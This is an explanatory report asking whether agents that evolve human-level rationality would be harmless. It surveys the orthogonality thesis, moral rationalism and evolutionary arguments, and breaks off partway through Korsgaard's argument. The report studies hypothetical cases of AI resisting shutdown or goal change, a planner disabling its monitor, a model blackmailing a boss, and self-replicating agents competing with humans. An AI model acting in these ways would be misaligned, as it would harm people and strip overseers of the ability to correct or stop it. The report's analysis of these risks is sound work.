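# Would agents that evolved human-level rationality be harmless to humans?

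## The claim, its premises and the terms needed to test it

An artificial agent is a computer program, sometimes with a robot body, that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal. Programmers can write such an agent by hand, train it on data or evolve it. To evolve agents, they start with a varied population, let the more successful ones leave more copies, add small random changes to the copies and repeat the cycle over many generations. Natural selection produced human reasoning in roughly this way, so a computer might conceivably produce reasoners too. Some people who find this plausible also think that an agent that became as rational as a human would, for that reason, not harm humanity.

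The strongest form of the expectation, which this report calls the harmlessness claim, is that any agent as rational as a human will refrain from harming humanity, whatever its origin or goals. If this were true, developers who evolved agents would only need to ensure that they reasoned well enough. Good conduct would follow without anyone having to specify, test for or enforce it.

The claim is attractive because the most rational creatures anyone has met are also the only ones with courts, moral philosophy and hospitals for strangers. History seems to support it too. In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of his book on machine conscience, J. Storrs Hall points out that human genes have hardly changed in forty thousand years, yet in that time people went from small tribes in more or less constant war to largely peaceful societies that span a continent. Hall thinks people got better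 mostly because they got smarter. If Anyone Builds It's *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to a book on the dangers of superintelligence, rejects a similar inference, in which people learn why evolution favoured various human traits and conclude that human niceness reflects a larger trend that would hold for any mind. Humans are a single case. Compassion arose in them alongside intelligence, language, long childhoods and group living, and we cannot tell from one species which of these produced it.

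### Terms

*Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), which the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro published on the website Self-Aware Systems, describes a robot whose only reward comes from winning as many chess games as possible against good players. Winning is its *final goal*, something an agent wants for its own sake. Staying switched on is an *instrumental goal*, something an agent wants because it helps with another goal, since the robot can't win games if it is unplugged. Omohundro argues that instrumental goals can lead to harmful behaviour even when the final goal looks harmless.

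*Instrumental rationality* is skill at choosing means that serve whatever goals the agent has. The robot shows it by studying an opponent's past games before a match. *Intelligence* is the broader ability to learn and to solve unfamiliar problems with limited knowledge and resources. An agent uses it to make the forecasts and plans that such choices need, and a robot that can work out the rules of a new game by watching two people play has some intelligence. Neither term implies anything about whether chess is worth devoting a life to, but *substantive rationality* does, because in this richer sense some goals are themselves unreasonable to hold. Many philosophers would call a person who starves while counting blades of grass irrational, even if the person counts with perfect efficiency.

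In the study of evolution, *fitness* is expected success at leaving copies or descendants in a given environment. For example, a dark moth has higher fitness on sooty bark than on pale bark, where birds can easily see it. A *proxy* is a drive or goal that went along with success during selection but may no longer do so later. A taste for sugar helped people's ancestors find scarce calories, but it now contributes to tooth decay.

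An agent is *harmless* if it does not kill, injure or subjugate people. A surveying robot that stays on an empty asteroid is harmless in this sense. *Human-compatible values* are final goals that leave humans alive, free and unharmed when a powerful agent pursues them. They need not resemble human values. An agent devoted to coral reefs, but unwilling to harm or subjugate anyone to protect them, would have human-compatible values even if it cared nothing for music or family. An agent can also be harmless without having human-compatible values. For example, an agent that wants to be rid of people is harmless as long as it has no means of attacking them.

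Being harmless therefore requires much less than sharing human values. According to LessWrong's 2012 wiki entry *Benevolence*, a good outcome depends on an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with the full range of human intellectual abilities, that seeks human welfare and the full set of human values as a final goal. An agent could lack that goal and still harm no one, so evidence that artificial minds would be alien does not refute the harmlessness claim. Sharing human values would not guarantee harmlessness either, because those values include loyalty to one's own side in a war.

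The phrase "as rational as a human" is even looser. It may refer to an average adult, in which case the claim must be reconciled with the harm that average adults have done to one another. It may refer to an ideal reasoner who draws every valid inference and overlooks nothing, a standard no human has met. Or it may mean only that a system matches people at paid work such as programming or accounting. An argument that an ideal reasoner would be moved by moral reasons does not apply to an agent that merely writes software as well as a professional.

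### Three routes to the claim

People arrive at the harmlessness claim through reason, through prudence or through evolution. The route through reason runs as follows.

1. Moral requirements are requirements of reason, so an agent that reasons well enough will recognise them.
2. A rational agent acts on the requirements it recognises.
3. Morality forbids harming humanity.
4. An agent as rational as a human being reasons well enough to recognise moral requirements.

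Conclusion: any agent as rational as a human being will refrain from harming humanity.

Philosophers call the view behind the first two premises moral rationalism. *Logical Foundations for Ethical AI*, a paper on the technology entrepreneur Nova Spivack's website, claims that core ethical principles follow from pure rationality and are "as irrefutable as mathematical theorems". *David Chalmers’ “The Singularity”*, a summary of a paper by the philosopher David Chalmers, says that if Kant was right that reason governs values, and Hume was wrong to separate the two, then a more rational machine will have better values. Pearce (2019), in *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, gives a reason to doubt the premise that morality forbids harming humanity. He argues that a mind that could take up every perspective at once would have no special bias towards humans, and that a benevolent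 one might not want "omnivorous killer apes" to go on as they are. On this argument, a perfectly moral agent could still harm humans.

The route through prudence needs no moral premise at all.

1. A rational agent chooses the means that best serve its final goals, whatever those are.
2. Peace with humans always serves an agent's final goals better than harming them does.
3. An agent as rational as a human being has enough foresight to see this.

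Conclusion: any agent as rational as a human being will refrain from harming humanity.

The great advantage of this route is that it requires only instrumental rationality. *Waser's 3 Goals of Morality*, a post by the AI researcher Mark Waser, says that the agent will be ethical in order to get assistance, prevent interference and achieve its own goals. The argument depends almost entirely on the word "always" in the premise about peace. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute present a mathematical model of agents whose actions consume and produce resources. Rational agents in the model trade and cooperate only as long as this gains them more than they could take by force. Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, reports a related point from a talk by the researcher Joshua Fox, that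 benevolence of this kind depends on other people's capacity to monitor, punish and reward. Such benevolence also leaves the agent's final goals unchanged, so a change in the balance of power could end the peace without any change in the agent.

On the evolutionary route, rationality does not itself produce good conduct. It is the mark of a history that also produced kindness.

1. Evolution produces human-level rationality only among social agents, which must cooperate to succeed.
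2. Selection among such agents leaves them with kindness as a final goal.
3. Their kindness extends to human beings.
4. It lasts as the agents gain ability and power.

Conclusion: any agent that has evolved human-level rationality will refrain from harming humanity.

This conclusion covers only evolved agents, which is enough for a developer who evolves agents. Hall gives it some support by describing the human moral capacity as an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that rival strategies cannot displace once it is common. However, If Anyone Builds It traces human empathy to a shortcut. Early humans had to predict other humans, and the easiest way was to use their own similar brains to simulate their neighbours' feelings, so they partly felt those feelings themselves. A mind that learned to predict others by different means might never come to share their feelings. Even agents that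 became kind inside a simulation would have learned by dealing with one another, without ever meeting a human. Much would also depend on whether people controlled the selection, as breeders do, or variants multiplied on their own. The summary of Chalmers's paper singles out superhuman AI produced by evolutionary algorithms as "worrying".

In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) divided the possible sources of benevolence slightly differently, into direct instrumental motives, lasting benevolent dispositions, and concern for human welfare for its own sake. They judged each insufficient, or unlikely to appear in a highly intelligent system that nobody had deliberately designed to have it.

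### Guaranteed, likely or merely possible

Any of these arguments might succeed in part, so three claims need to be kept separate. Rationality *guarantees harmlessness* if no rational agent harms humanity, and a single exception refutes this claim. It *makes harmlessness likely* if it leaves only a small share of the agents that people will produce disposed to do harm. This claim is about frequencies, so it can survive exceptions. Rationality *is compatible with harmlessness* if at least one rational agent is harmless, as any peaceable person shows.

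Billions of rational humans live without attacking their neighbours, which shows that rationality is compatible with peace. It does not show that rationality tends to produce peace, because upbringing, police or inherited fellow feeling might be the cause. It also does not guarantee that agents that evolve human-level rationality will be peaceful, since they may have none of those things. Even a real tendency would allow exceptions, and these matter more the more powerful the agents are. One violent agent able to disable a country's power grid could do far more harm than a burglar in a city.

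Critics of the claim can make the opposite mistake of treating the mere possibility of a rational agent with monstrous goals as evidence of how often such agents will appear. *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes possibility from likelihood. It discusses the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The post concedes that the thesis remains logically possible but rejects it as a prediction about future systems that descend from today's language models. It forecasts that these systems will be benevolent but does not claim that this is guaranteed.

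### Authors who come close

No canonical text asserts the harmlessness claim in its universal form, though Waser probably comes nearest. Omohundro had warned that AIs without explicit goals to the contrary would be likely to behave like human sociopaths in their pursuit of resources. In *Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self*, Waser (2014) recalls replying in 2008 that humans are the "existence proof" of the opposite, and that any intelligence with adequate foresight is "guaranteed to realize" that disregard for others works only until they retaliate. This is the prudence route stated as a guarantee, and it contains the slide just described, since an existence proof establishes only that something is possible.

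Fox and Shulman replied by asking what happens if the AI is so powerful that humans cannot threaten it. Waser holds that many diverse entities outperform a single immense one, so sociability must eventually win even without a threat. But he grants that a badly designed intelligence could stay sociopathic "for long enough to be a problem", and that humans are restrained by their moral sense, not their rationality. He therefore wants builders to give machines moral emotions that they could no more edit out than people can edit out guilt or shame, a safeguard that would be unnecessary if the harmlessness claim were true.

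Hall's emphasis changed over time. In *Ethics for Machines* (2000), he expected humans to become the lower-order creatures before long and urged them to teach machines their responsibilities first. He thought rules that merely singled humans out for protection would not last, because a smarter machine would find the loopholes or reprogram itself. In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, he puts more trust in intelligence itself. He argues that cheating helps only in the short run, that a smarter agent is more likely to notice this, and that an AI with no fixed lifespan would have to hide a crime forever. He concludes that AIs "stand a very good chance of being better moral creatures than we are".

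Hall claims only a very good chance, and he qualifies it heavily. He expects plenty of AIs to be "simply selfish if not worse". He thinks someone will almost certainly build an AI without a conscience, a "superhuman psychopath", which directly contradicts the harmlessness claim. In a lecture, he also worried that self-interest would spread through evolution. Engineers copy the designs that work better, but once AIs help to design their successors, those that favour their own ideas will gain an edge. He hoped that selfish machines might find moral conduct to their own advantage.

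The physicist David Deutsch accepts a premise that should support the claim but denies the conclusion. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he argues that anything that can create explanations thinks in fundamentally the same way as a human being and counts as a person. He concludes that AGIs could be very dangerous, "exactly as humans are", and has no doubt that some will be criminals. He thinks the way to make AGIs safe is to give them full rights and membership of an open society, and that an enslaved AGI would be morally entitled to rebel. In Joseph Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, he estimates that at most about one child in 100 million grows up to be a serious danger to society, and adds that nobody has a foolproof method of preventing this. That rate is very low, but it would still mean up to about eighty dangerous people among eight billion.

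Deutsch also considers evolving AGIs from a population of ape-like programs in a virtual environment. He writes that the experiment, if it succeeded, would be the most immoral in history, because nobody knows how to reach that outcome without causing vast suffering. He says nobody knows how to keep the new minds from settling into a static culture either. He believes this happened to early humans, who had the mental capacity of modern people and used it for hundreds of thousands of years to enforce conformity on their children.

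## Can any level of intelligence serve any goal?

Rationality alone does not make agents harmless if a highly rational agent can have a final goal that harming people would serve. The best-known case that such agents are possible is the orthogonality thesis, named by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) called intelligence and final goals "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", meaning that "more or less any" pairing of the two is possible in principle. If intelligence and goals were the two axes of a graph, almost every point would represent a possible agent, including a highly intelligent one whose only goal is to count grains of sand.

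The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very simple system may have no room for complicated motives, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, a 2013 defence of the thesis, concedes that it is false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complex that they cripple the agent, such as one that takes twenty years to check, then argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal. These exceptions don't support the harmlessness claim, because a goal can be simple, make no mention of intelligence and still require people's deaths.

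### Weak, strong and practical forms

People use the name "orthogonality thesis" for claims of very different strength. The weak form is that an agent could exist with any level of intelligence and more or less any goal. Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in the AI Alignment Forum's wiki, distinguishes this from a strong form, which adds that such an agent involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself, and need not be twisted, inefficient or blind to some fact about itself. The practical form is that there is little link between intelligence and good goals among the agents that people will actually build or evolve.

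The usual example is a clever agent that wants only to make paperclips. On the weak form, such an agent could exist. On the strong form, it would be no harder to design than an equally clever agent with any other manageable goal. On the practical form, learning that a new system is very intelligent gives us little reason to expect it to be kinder than the paperclip maker.

The weak form is enough to defeat a guarantee of harmlessness, since one possible agent that is both rational and harmful is a counterexample. Defenders could limit their claim to agents that will actually exist, but then something other than rationality must keep harmful ones from arising. The evolutionary argument relies on the agent's history. It must be tested separately, because an agent may be possible even if no evolutionary process would produce it.

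The weak form is not enough to predict danger, because it leaves open how many harmful agents there will be. The strong form does not predict harm either, since under it, kind agents are as easy to design as any others. Yudkowsky uses the thesis to argue that people can build a nice AI, and that if they fail, the AI will not decide to be nice on its own. Bostrom adds in a footnote that the thesis does not make it easy in practice to give a superintelligence, a mind far beyond human ability, any goal one likes. Armstrong sees it mainly as a warning to designers that intelligence will not guarantee good goals. Anyone who forecasts danger must therefore defend the practical form or show what kinds of agents particular building methods produce.

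### The arguments for the thesis

The oldest argument comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that reason discovers what is true and which means will work, while the passions supply the aims. Hume also complained that moralists move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. In Yudkowsky's example, we can see through the window that the sun is shining and infer from some physics that it is warmer outdoors. To conclude that we ought to go out, we need a further premise, such as that it is better to be warm than cold.

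One argument that intelligent agents would be kind is that enough intelligence gives an agent certain beliefs, which then give it certain motives. Bostrom uses Hume to challenge the second step, which fails if beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. An agent could believe that people will starve if it takes their farmland and have no desire that would lead it to act on that belief.

Hume may have been wrong that beliefs cannot motivate on their own, but Bostrom's argument does not depend on that view. If some beliefs can motivate, an agent might still have a desire strong enough to override them, or a highly intelligent agent might lack those beliefs. Someone might also build a system that had nothing we would recognise as beliefs and desires but still steered the world towards a chosen goal.

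The answer depends largely on what intelligence means. Bostrom uses the word for skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which is close to instrumental rationality. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures except those on Tuesdays. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on any other day. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man might still be intelligent in Bostrom's sense if he were superb at arranging his life so that all his pains fell on Tuesdays.

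Defining "rational" to exclude any agent with such a preference, or with a desire to maximise paperclips, makes the harmlessness claim easier to defend but much less useful. Yudkowsky points out that defining intelligence to exclude paperclip maximisers would not make them any less powerful. A developer who had evolved an excellent planner would still need to find out whether it was rational in this stricter sense, and could not tell from its skill at planning.

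Armstrong describes ways to get an intelligent agent with a given goal, G. He begins with AIXI, a mathematical recipe for an ideal agent that takes any reward signal and finds the actions that earn the most reward. No real computer can run AIXI, but we can imagine an ideal agent of this sort, with the goal G, designing a machine that could exist in our world and would pursue G. If the design would work, such a machine is possible even though the ideal agent could never be built.

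Someone who denies the thesis must therefore name a goal, G, for which this designer would fail. Armstrong argues that they must also claim that a human society with a million years, vast resources and every incentive could not build a machine with that goal, and that no evolutionary pressures could ever produce one. Because a society can itself act as an intelligent agent, they must also claim that the society could not achieve G by its own efforts. He finds this last claim contrary to everything we know about human nature.

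Armstrong's designs for human-level agents are more concrete. Some people with a gun to their heads would do almost anything the gunman ordered, and they would use all their intelligence to do it. Armstrong proposes to recreate this situation inside one program. One part is a human-level planner that cares most about its own survival. The other part is a monitor that measures progress towards G and punishes or erases the planner if progress stalls. The monitor can be quite stupid, yet the whole system pursues G with the planner's full ability.

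For superhuman agents, Armstrong's argument uses an Oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world. A human-level AI with goal G could ask the Oracle what each available action would lead to, then take the one that served G best. Anyone who thinks this must fail has to explain why accurate forecasts would be available only to agents with the right goals. Armstrong also repeats an online commentator's question about how good a chess computer would have to get before it started feeding the hungry.

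Armstrong says that these thought experiments make the thesis more likely for agents people could build, but do not prove it. The gunman design, for instance, works only if the planner never finds a way to disable the part that threatens it. To assess the harmlessness claim, though, we need the thesis to hold only at the human level, and Armstrong has a simpler argument for that. If any person has ever had a certain goal, a digital copy of that person's brain would have it too. The human motives he surveys include those of saints, firefighters and serial killers.

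Yudkowsky begins his argument by supposing that aliens credibly promised us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we made. We would have no special trouble planning for this. We would ask how many paperclips each plan would yield, search for plans with a high yield, and remember to grow food and eat in the meantime. How many paperclips a plan would yield is a factual question, and the answer doesn't depend on why we ask. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could therefore find the same plans without any payment, so planning would not stop it from pursuing that goal.

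The argument does not cover goals that nobody could plan for, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. A possible weakness is that an agent that really wanted paperclips might need a mental defect to keep it from noticing how pointless they are, and the defect would limit its intelligence. Yudkowsky accepts that this would refute the strong form, but he sees no need for such a defect. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he would foresee the murders and does not want them. Similarly, a paperclip maker would refuse to become kind because it would foresee that fewer paperclips would result.

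### A worked example

Suppose two agents each run a paperclip factory and must choose between two plans. Plan A makes 100 clips and harms nobody. Plan B makes 140 clips and harms 10 people. Both agents know this, and both choose the same way. They list the plans, predict the results, score them and take the plan with the higher score.

The first agent counts only clips. It scores plan A at 100 and plan B at 140, so it picks B. The second agent also counts clips, but subtracts 10 for every person harmed. Plan A harms no one and plan B harms ten people, so it scores A at 100 and B at 140 − (10 × 10) = 40, and picks A. The agents have the same beliefs and run the same search, and differ only in their scoring rules. Telling the first agent that plan B harms people wouldn't change its choice, because it already knows this and its scoring rule ignores harm.

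A little concern for people may not stop an agent from harming them. If an agent subtracts *w* clips for each person harmed, plan B scores 140 − 10*w* and plan A scores 100, so the agent prefers plan A only when *w* is greater than 4. An agent with *w* = 3 has some concern for people but still picks plan B, by 110 to 100.

Greater intelligence would let both agents find more plans. They might find plan C, which makes 500 clips and harms 30 people. The second agent would then switch to it, since 500 − 300 = 200. Or they might find plan D, which makes 600 clips and harms nobody. Both agents would choose that one, even though the first has no concern for people. Whether more intelligence helps or hurts people thus depends on which plans there are to find and on the size of *w*, which the search does not set.

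The example assumes that the scoring rule is separate from the agent's beliefs and stays fixed while the agent thinks. Critics of the thesis dispute both assumptions.

### Would a cleverer agent revise its goal?

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) object to how people use the thesis to argue that AI could end humanity. They set out the argument as follows.

1. People may well build a superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
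2. However intelligent an agent is, its goals could be anything at all.

Conclusion: a superintelligent AI might bring about human extinction.

They think both premises are true only if "intelligence" means something different in each. An AI that escaped human control would need general intelligence, the kind people have, but more of it. The second premise is true of instrumental intelligence, the ability to pursue a given goal without questioning it. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who must notice how the battlefield is changing, redefine the problem and perhaps lose a battle to win the war. Only an agent with the general's kind of ability could outwit humanity, and they see no reason why it couldn't reflect on its goals.

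Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program. People who worry about AI readily suppose it would realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. But they don't suppose it would realise that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary.

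Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that a superintelligent agent could consider all of these thoughts, but would judge them by the goal it already has. Suppose a paperclip maximiser wonders whether to devote itself to preserving ecosystems instead. While it is deciding, its criterion for a better goal is still the number of paperclips. Switching would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its current goal. The general in the comparison reasons the same way when she gives up the battle for the sake of a war she already wanted to win.

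The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a supremely intelligent machine could not rise above a goal as narrow as making paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would have had a different goal from the start, something like making paperclips until it found a worthier goal. He allows exceptions. For example, a more powerful machine might threaten to destroy the paperclip maximiser and every clip it found, but offer 10<sup>17</sup> clips if the maximiser took up ecosystem preservation. The maximiser would then rewrite its own goal, because that would lead to more clips.

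Häggström admits that his reply is somewhat circular. It assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal of this kind, which is part of what he set out to defend. He would also give up most of the reply if there were moral truths that every sufficiently intelligent agent had to discover and obey.

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung separates moral understanding from moral motivation. A superintelligence might write the best papers in ethics and have no wish to act on their conclusions. He argues that to undermine the orthogonality thesis, a critic would have to show that an agent cannot have or learn certain abilities without certain final goals. Müller and Cannon can point out that humans reflect on what they live for and sometimes change it. Dung answers that intelligence and goals might be independent in AI systems but not in humans, because the two are very different.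 This reply is weaker for an agent that evolved, since it might resemble humans more closely.

Even if Müller and Cannon are right, their argument does little to support the claim of harmlessness. An agent that can revise its goals can revise them for the worse, and people have reasoned their way into wars as well as out of them. Müller and Cannon also accept that instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

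### Do beliefs and values come apart?

The factory agents kept their beliefs separate from their scoring rule. In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor doubts that real minds divide so neatly. Goals would be orthogonal to intelligence if the two were wholly independent, and diagonal to it if all agents came to share the same goals as they grew more intelligent. Taylor thinks the relationship is oblique, somewhere between the two. More intelligence tends to change an agent's values without making everyone's values the same.

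One reason some goals may not suit every level of intelligence is that agents define their goals in terms of what they believe exists. As they learn more, those categories may change or disappear, and it may be unclear what the old goal now requires. A mind of roughly human intelligence could naturally care about paperclips, but that goal may be awkward for a mind that understands the world in terms of some deeper physics. At lower levels of intelligence, an animal whose brain is too simple for social life is unlikely to have the values of a social animal.

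Taylor also has a mathematical argument, which starts from the standard theory of choice. An agent considers the various ways the world might be, and picks the action *a* with the highest total

Σ *P*(*w*) × *U*(*r*(*a*, *w*)),

where *P*(*w*) is the probability that the agent gives to world *w*, and *U* is the value it puts on the result *r* of taking the action in that world. Now suppose that we double the weight of every rainy world and halve the value of every result in it. The two changes cancel out. If rain and dry weather were equally likely before, their probabilities are now 2/3 and 1/3. A result worth 6 in the rain used to add 1/2 × 6 = 3 to the total, and it now adds 2/3 × 3 = 2. A result worth 6 in the dry also used to add 3, and it now adds 1/3 × 6 = 2. Every total shrinks by the same proportion, so the agent makes the same choices as before.

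An observer who saw only those choices could not tell whether the agent expected more rain or cared more about what happened when it rained. Taylor infers that if intelligence changes beliefs, we should not expect it to leave values unchanged. The same point applies to the argument about paid paperclip makers, which replaces a strange desire with a strange belief that aliens will reward us for clips. More intelligent people would revise their beliefs about what the aliens wanted and what counted as a clip, so this stand-in for a goal would also change as intelligence grew.

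In a comment on the post *Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis*, Taylor discusses training a program to play the video game Minecraft by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns whatever behaviour earns reward. Rewarding the program only for beating the game fails in practice. Rewarding it for exploring and finding resources as well makes it much more likely to win, but also gives it goals other than winning. Dung draws nearly the opposite lesson from reinforcement learning. He holds that a system can learn to excel at more or less any reward, including foolish ones, and mentions game programs that moved in endless circles to collect points. But he makes an exception for rewards that come too rarely, which is the problem with rewarding the Minecraft program only for winning. A training method can therefore make some goals much easier to instil than others, but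 the easier goals may have nothing to do with kindness.

These arguments weigh against the strong form but hardly affect the weak one. Taylor grants that something like a paperclip maximiser seems possible, and denies that obliqueness implies that superintelligent AI would be morally good. Taylor's rough guess is that intelligence and values are only about three degrees apart, while one reader suggested sixty, and Taylor admits it is unclear what the number would measure. To support even a tendency towards harmlessness, the link between intelligence and values would have to favour human safety in particular, and none of these arguments gives a reason to think it does.

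### The frame problem

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that intelligence cannot work without values, which is the kind of argument Dung asks for. He starts from the frame problem, an old difficulty in AI. An agent in a realistic situation cannot examine everything that might affect its decision, so it needs some way to tell what is relevant. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns faces 30<sup>60</sup>, or roughly 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, possible sequences. A 500-word answer drawn from a 10,000-word vocabulary could take 10<sup>2000</sup> forms. No computer could score them all, and outside such well-defined settings there is no limit to what might happen next.

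A paperclip maximiser that set out to remove every obstacle would have to deal with hurricanes, termites, burrowing rodents and software bugs, and each remedy would create new problems. For example, replacing wood with metal keeps out termites, but the metal can rust. Heylighen concludes that such an agent could never carry out the grand plans that people fear.

Living things cope because evolution has given them values that act as filters. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before any poison can kill it, so the animal doesn't have to work out what the berry would do. Heylighen argues that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, picked up similar filters from human writing. They build an answer out of plausible next steps, and the values of human authors shape what is plausible. A language model asked to maximise paperclip production would never suggest human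 flesh as a raw material. He therefore thinks that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models.

Heylighen is surely right that an intelligent agent needs some way to ignore most of the world, but it does not follow that the filter must include concern for people. Chess programs play far better than any human despite the game's 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> sequences, and they select moves by estimating which positions lead to a win. Those estimates are values in Heylighen's sense, and they serve only winning. Likewise, a skilled embezzler is good at noticing what is relevant to stealing a company's money.

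Heylighen could answer that chess is a closed world, and that success in an open world requires many values that limit one another. This is a fair reason to doubt that an agent with a single goal would be very capable. But a mixture of motives can easily include hostility or indifference to outsiders, as it does in many people.

He accepts that language models can do harm. Users may ask for bomb instructions, and a model with the goal of saving a user's job might look for evidence to blackmail the boss with. How trained models behave is something to measure. His view of evolved agents is almost the opposite of the claim that they would be harmless. He warns that if selection came to favour AI agents that could grow and reproduce on their own, they could evolve values that conflict with ours and might compete with us for electricity. He advises against giving AI agents the ability to replicate.

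### From possible to probable

In *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, Cooper (2022) argues that advocates of the orthogonality thesis, when challenged, retreat to the modest claim that high intelligence could in theory go with almost any motives. At other times, Cooper says, they write as if they had shown that AI is quite likely to be unfriendly, or even that intelligence and motives have almost nothing to do with each other. In a poll Cooper ran, 14 of 16 people took the thesis to imply at most an extremely weak relationship between the two. When Cooper reworded the question, 10 of 13 chose options about theoretical possibility. The samples are tiny, but the shift suggests that the thesis's name confuses people.

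Some arguments for the orthogonality thesis make it easy to confuse what is possible with what is likely. Yudkowsky observes that if a million bits specify a mind, there are 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible minds, so the claim that some mind has a given property has that many chances to be true. This is a good reason to think that a paperclip maximiser is possible, but it doesn't show how likely one is, because developers do not pick designs at random. Similarly, Armstrong argues against the view that all superintelligent systems built by humans would end up with one of a few goals. He could be right even if most of those systems had good goals.

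Cooper sketches several ways in which this might happen. Almost all developers want AI that leaves humanity alive, and it may be about as easy to build as any other kind. Or simulated evolution may be the most practical way to create such minds, and it may give them motives like those of other evolved creatures. Cooper takes no view on how likely these possibilities are. Anyone who predicts disaster or safety needs evidence about whether they are real. Cooper also thinks the modest claim is so weak that it has almost no practical relevance. That is too dismissive when someone plans to rely on a guarantee, because the modest claim is enough to rule one out.

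### Selection for intelligence itself

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser could exist and that intelligence does not imply human morality. But it argues that the goal of maximising paperclips would not survive for long among agents that improve themselves and compete. The essay draws on the philosopher Nick Land, who argued that drives such as self-preservation and the pursuit of resources begin as means and become ends. On this view, selection favours agents that value intelligence for its own sake.

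The proposed mechanism is that a fixed goal, such as making paperclips, handicaps a self-improving agent. The agent must preserve a human-scale concept of bent wire through every revolution in its understanding of physics. It must keep treating paperclips as its final goal after learning that this goal was an accident of its training, and it must reject changes to its motives that would make it more adaptable. A rival that simply wants to become more intelligent has none of these handicaps. The essay cites weak support from human history, where an urge to explore the next valley grew into space science, and a craving for status somehow led to rockets and abstract mathematics.

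A paperclip maximiser could also do science and gather resources, because both lead to more clips. The essay grants this but answers that selection also tests whether an agent's motives hold up in the long run. However, it never estimates how much a foolish goal would handicap an agent, and a small handicap might not determine which agents survive. The handicap might also come too late to matter if one agent with a foolish goal defeated all its rivals first. The essay treats this possibility as the crux, and replies that even a sole ruler would need intelligence to watch for threats, repair itself and police its descendants. It would, but it could do all of these things in order to make more paperclips.

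One reader doubted that selection favours intelligence so strongly, because ants do extremely well with very little of it, and small programs that replicated quickly and copied one another's tricks might outcompete much cleverer ones. The author answered that ants are not competing with us for control of the future, and that if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. The author also wrote that it would count against the essay's argument if increasingly capable models kept their literal training targets even as their understanding of the world changed, or if agents with narrow goals regularly beat intelligence-seekers in complex environments.

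If the essay is right, AIs are unlikely to end up as paperclip maximisers, but people are no safer. An agent that wants ever more intelligence has a use for the energy and materials that people need to live. The essay says that "no love for humans follows". When a reader warned that a reflective AI might come to value itself above humans in a conflict, the author agreed and denied arguing that peaceful coexistence was likely.

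## Does reason itself forbid harming others?

The orthogonality thesis draws on Hume's idea that reason serves whatever aims an agent already has. Moral rationalists reject that idea, and their view is the best philosophical support for the claim that such agents would be harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* explains that, in the tradition of the eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant, reasons for being moral come from the nature of rational agency rather than from anyone's interests or desires, so moral obligations bind all rational beings. On this view, a machine that had evolved inside a computer and never met a human would have the same moral duties as humans.

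Even if reason forbids harming others, that would not guarantee harmlessness, because people often break their obligations. But rationalists must first show that an agent with no concern for others is making a mistake in its reasoning. Kant, the contemporary philosopher Christine Korsgaard and the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick looked for that mistake in different places.

### Kant's universal law

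Kant held that whoever acts for a reason acts on a rule, and that an agent should act only on rules it could will everyone to follow. His best-known example is a man who borrows money by promising a repayment he knows he can't make. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises and the man couldn't get his loan by making one, so he can't consistently will everyone to follow his rule.

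Violence fails the test in a slightly different way. We can imagine a world in which everyone kills whoever stands in their way, but an agent with plans of its own could hardly want to live there, since others would be ready to kill it too.

An indifferent agent can accept that anyone in its position would have the same reason to act, without limiting itself to rules it could want everyone to follow. Chess players know that their opponents have as good a reason to win as they do, but they don't want their opponents to win. A machine that seized a town's power supply could accept that the townspeople had good reason to stop it. It would not be contradicting itself, because its plan never required everyone else to do the same.

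A powerful agent might even pass Kant's test with a narrower rule, such as taking what it needs from beings too weak to fight back, because it would lose nothing if everyone followed that rule. Kantians can reply that no agent stays secure forever, but then the duty not to harm others depends on the balance of power. They can also reply that the agent is really acting on a different rule, but philosophers have never agreed on how to tell which rule an agent is acting on.

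### Korsgaard's step from my humanity to yours

Korsgaard (1992), in *The Sources of Normativity*, tries to show that an agent's concern for itself already involves a commitment to others. Her argument, much simplified, is as follows.

1. An agent that can reflect can step back from any desire and ask whether to act on it, so it needs reasons.
2. It finds reasons in the roles and identities it values, such as being a parent or a scientist.
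3. It needs such identities only because it is a reflective being that cannot act without reasons. Korsgaard, like Kant, calls this its humanity.
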